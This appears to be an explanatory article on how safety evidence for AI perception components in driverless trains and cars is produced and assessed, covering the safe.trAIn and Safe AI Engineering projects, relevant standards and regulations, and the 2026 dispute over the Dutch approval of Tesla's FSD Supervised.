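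In *Absicherungsprozess und -toolbox für KI-basierte Komponenten*, an undated abstract from the engineering company IAV, Knaak and Kruschel identify a similar gap. There are many abstract requirements for safe AI and good tests for specific technical properties, but they see no structured way to get from the test results to the requirements. People assemble each safety argument by hand. Knaak and Kruschel propose a process that follows the AI component through its life cycle, with tools that automate part of the work.

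### safe.trAIn

The project safe.trAIn worked on this problem for driverless regional trains from January 2022 to March 2025. In *safe.trAIn*, the final report of the Fraunhofer institutes involved, Weiß, Drabek and colleagues describe example safety cases for two components, one that detects the track and one that combines sensor data. They split each argument into robustness, performance, data quality and transparency, and broke these down until they could name measurable evidence.

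They then had to decide whether they had enough evidence. They collected the partners' metrics, sorted them by the safety property each addressed, and counted metrics based on similar principles only once. Few metrics dealt with explainability, so they looked for more. Some metrics addressed several properties and others none, and it was often hard to tell how much two metrics overlapped.

Weiß and colleagues conclude that no established procedure exists for judging whether a given number of metrics is enough for a property. They considered checking the metrics against the evidence named in the GSN tree, but this requires a complete and sufficiently good tree. They also considered deriving the necessary metrics from standards, but the standards were too abstract to determine how much coverage is enough.

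One of the project's own metrics shows how hard it is to put a number on an inspection. Analysts used a program called ScrutinAI to look through a model's results, pick out groups of people by properties such as size or clothing, and inspect individual images. The metric, called visual inspection coverage, is

coverage = hours spent / hours considered necessary

but it drops to zero if the analysts find an unacceptable weakness. If the experts consider 40 hours necessary and an analyst finds nothing in 30, the coverage is 0.75.

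A development version of the project's person detector scored 0. On a test set of railway scenes, it found 849 of 4,995 pedestrians (17%) and raised 69 false alarms. The analysts saw cases where the detector found one of two people standing side by side and missed the other, and crowded streets where it missed several people. Some of the false alarms were on railway equipment. Others arose because the detector's boxes differed in style from the labelled ones, so they were partly due to the test.

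The detection rate of 17% includes many people who are only a few pixels tall. The analysts assumed that the detector must not miss anyone 36 pixels tall and may miss people under 30, but they warned that small or distant people can matter for safety. This is especially true for trains, which need longer-range sensors than cars do. Safety engineers therefore have to decide which people count before anyone can interpret the rate. The analysts also suggested that the developers might exclude inner-city areas from the operating conditions. An assessor could accept that, but would then need evidence that the train never relies on the detector there.

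A score of 0 is informative because the analyst can show the images behind it. A score of 1 is much weaker evidence, since a careless analyst who finds nothing gets the same score as a careful one. The developer could also raise the score by lowering the number of hours considered necessary. An assessor could guard against both problems by planting a known weakness in a copy of the detector and seeing whether the analyst finds it.

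Weiß and colleagues also developed a method for detecting unlisted objects. For each listed kind of object, the program computes a typical pattern of features from five to ten example images. It then compares every part of a new image with these patterns and marks anything that matches none of them as unknown. On images from a railway test site with added objects, it marked a shopping trolley on the track and a small signal that was missing from the list. The researchers attribute such extra findings partly to the dummy objects in these images, which often didn't match the real objects in the examples. Such a monitor could reduce the doubt about wheelchair users in the worked example, but the assessor would first need to know the monitor's miss rate and false alarm rate.

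### Safe AI Engineering

The Safe AI Engineering project returned to pedestrian detection in March 2025. According to Fraunhofer IKS, it has a budget of 34.5 million euros and will develop and evaluate its method in three increasingly complex use cases. Its partners include Germany's federal road research institute and TÜV AI.Lab, which comes from the testing and certification field, so people with assessment experience can comment before the method is finished.

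Fraunhofer IKS plans to write safety requirements as design contracts, which state what a component guarantees and under which assumptions. For the detector in the worked example, the guarantee could be that it detects fewer than 1% of pedestrians late, and the assumptions could include a dry road, working street lamps and a clean lens. If another component checks the lens, its guarantee supports the assumption that the lens is clean. The institute also wants to calculate how far a component fulfils its contract and how much confidence the safety argument deserves. To do so, it will have to deal with the problem of dependent evidence that also affects Dempster-Shafer theory.

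### A safety case that anyone can check

These projects published methods and selected results, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* presents the whole safety case for SMIRK, the pedestrian braking system. SMIRK was trained and tested in a simulator.

A reader who doubts that the 25 scenarios cover all pairs of conditions can open the scenario files and look for missing pairs. If any are missing by mistake, someone can add scenarios for them, rerun the detector and report whether the conclusion changes. If the safety case were closed, the reader would see only the claim that the tests cover all pairs.

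It is easier to be open about SMIRK than about a manufacturer's system. SMIRK is a research system for simple simulated scenes, so its developers had no recordings of real people to protect and no competitors. A manufacturer has both, and its safety case would be far longer.

### Whether the evidence improves assessors' judgements

There seems to be no published experiment that compares how accurately assessors judge the same detector with and without targeted test results. Weiß and colleagues surveyed the safe.trAIn partners on which explanation method would be most useful for the safety argument, but such a survey measures experts' preferences rather than the accuracy of their judgements.

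The students in Johnson and colleagues' study often drew wrong conclusions from groups of errors. Professional assessors may do better, but they may also trust a long safety case with many heatmaps more than it deserves.

Researchers could test whether weak slices, generated failures and concept checks help assessors judge detectors with planted weaknesses. They might give 40 assessors the same average miss rate and description of the intended use, and give half of them the additional evidence as well. Each assessor would approve or reject the detector and name the conditions in which it is unsafe. The researchers should include some sound detectors, because assessors who see a list of failures may reject everything.

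### What the rules require

The standards leave much of the judgement to the developer and the assessor. ISO 26262, the main automotive standard for malfunctions in electronic systems, sorts hazards by severity, exposure and controllability, and recommends stricter development methods for the more serious ones. It doesn't require a particular failure rate for software. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but whose design isn't good enough, such as a detector that misses people in fog. It requires developers to identify the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, reduce the risk from unknown ones, and set a measurable acceptance criterion for each hazard. The standard doesn't specify the number, so the 1% in the worked example would be the developer's choice, and the assessor should ask for the reason behind it.

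ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies the ideas of both standards to AI components. It covers safety requirements, data, testing and the assurance argument, but it doesn't set a general miss rate for pedestrians either. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before agreement on a full standard.

The UN rules on automated driving approved in June 2026 cover systems that drive without human supervision. The manufacturer must present a safety case for the system and show that it manages safety throughout development and use. The authority examines both, tests the vehicle, and receives reports from operation. A perception test can support the safety case, but the rules apply to the behaviour of the whole vehicle.

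The EU AI Act applies to vehicles mostly indirectly. Cars already need type approval, an authority's confirmation that a vehicle model meets the vehicle rules, and the act leaves them under that system. Most of the act's duties for high-risk AI, such as those on data quality, accuracy and robustness, therefore do not apply directly to a car's detector, but the European Commission has to take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

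European aviation guidance is more specific about the learned component. Applicants should define its operating conditions separately from those of the whole system, keep the test data independent of the training data, and quantify how much worse the model might do on new data than on the data used to develop it. For large networks, the available mathematical bounds on this difference are often too loose to be of much use, so an applicant may still depend on a large random sample.

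### The Dutch approval file

These rules let an assessor demand evidence that the public may never see. This became a dispute in 2026, when the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", a driver assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver remains responsible. Finland's transport agency dates the provisional national approval to 10 April (Traficom, 2026). Other EU countries can recognise it for their own roads.

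RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* states that the authority carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own. RDW also compared data from test vehicles that had driven in Europe with the system against data from recent Teslas without it. Tesla supplied data, but RDW says it validated how Tesla collected them and did not rely on Tesla alone. According to the trade newsletter EVwire, RDW cannot disclose everything because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during an approval.

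The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, objected within a week. Its *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) argued that the system appears to go beyond even the forthcoming amendments to the UN rules on driver assistance. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* records a formal request for the detailed evidence behind RDW's statement about the system's safety benefits. In June, ETSC's *Tesla "FSD (Supervised)"* (2026) urged ministers not to recognise the approval until its questions had been answered "in public, and by someone other than the manufacturer", and there was meaningful evidence from Dutch roads.

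*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. It also covers two fatal crashes in the United States in which Teslas had stopped in a live motorway lane with a driver assistance system engaged. In its reports to the US regulator on both crashes, Tesla withheld the crash description, software version and operating area as confidential business information. Without the software version, outsiders can't tell whether a crash involved the system that an authority tested or an earlier one.

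UA.News' *Tesla sought to reduce scope of FSD review in the Netherlands* summarises an Electrek article about a Reuters investigation, so it is third-hand. According to this summary, Tesla insisted on using its own test reports instead of having an RDW inspector present, and RDW proposed to monitor some of the testing remotely. Tesla also demanded advance notice of specific tests, and RDW agreed. RDW told Reuters that its dealings with manufacturers do not affect the independence or thoroughness of its assessment.

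For Reuters, seven road safety researchers examined a description of the method used in Tesla's European study. They criticised its small sample and its use of indirect signs of danger, such as hard braking and honking, and concluded that the data do not prove that the system prevents crashes or deaths. RDW has not published its own test data, so outsiders can't examine them in the same way.

According to EVwire, RDW cites nearly 40,000 Teslas that have driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since the approval with no relevant incidents. EVwire also says that Tesla now has to report every month instead of every year. If the kilometres are independent and comparable, the upper limit on the incident rate is one per 8 million kilometres. Fatal crashes are much rarer than that with ordinary drivers, so this record cannot show that the system saves lives. It also describes the system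 together with its supervising drivers, who may have corrected many errors. An outsider would also need to know what RDW counts as a relevant incident.

Developers have reasonable grounds for keeping the weights, the training data and the sensor design secret, since competitors could learn from them. Published test images also lose their value if a developer trains on them, which is a reason to hide future tests from the manufacturer. Advance notice of specific tests does the opposite. There may be practical reasons for such notice, since a test needs a track and a safety driver, but RDW could give the date and place without describing the scene. Once a test is over, publishing how many runs the car failed doesn't help anyone cheat on that test.

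An authority can also give independent assessors the full file under a duty of confidentiality. The assessors could rerun a sample of the tests and publish their conclusions, including any disagreements. This protects the trade secrets, but critics still have to trust the assessors' choice of tests. Publishing a summary of the selection rule and the results by condition would let critics check that choice.

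Other countries could use such a summary. Traficom says it is assessing the system's safety particularly in Finnish conditions, so it would help to know how many of the Dutch runs took place on snow or in the dark. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, says EU member states may vote on the system, now called "Tesla Assisted Driving", on 15 December. According to UA.News, approval requires 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65% of the EU's population. Before such a vote, RDW could publish how many of its 1,000 runs involved a pedestrian, how many of those were at dusk or in rain, how often the driver had to intervene, and which software version each run used, since a competitor could not rebuild the system from this information.
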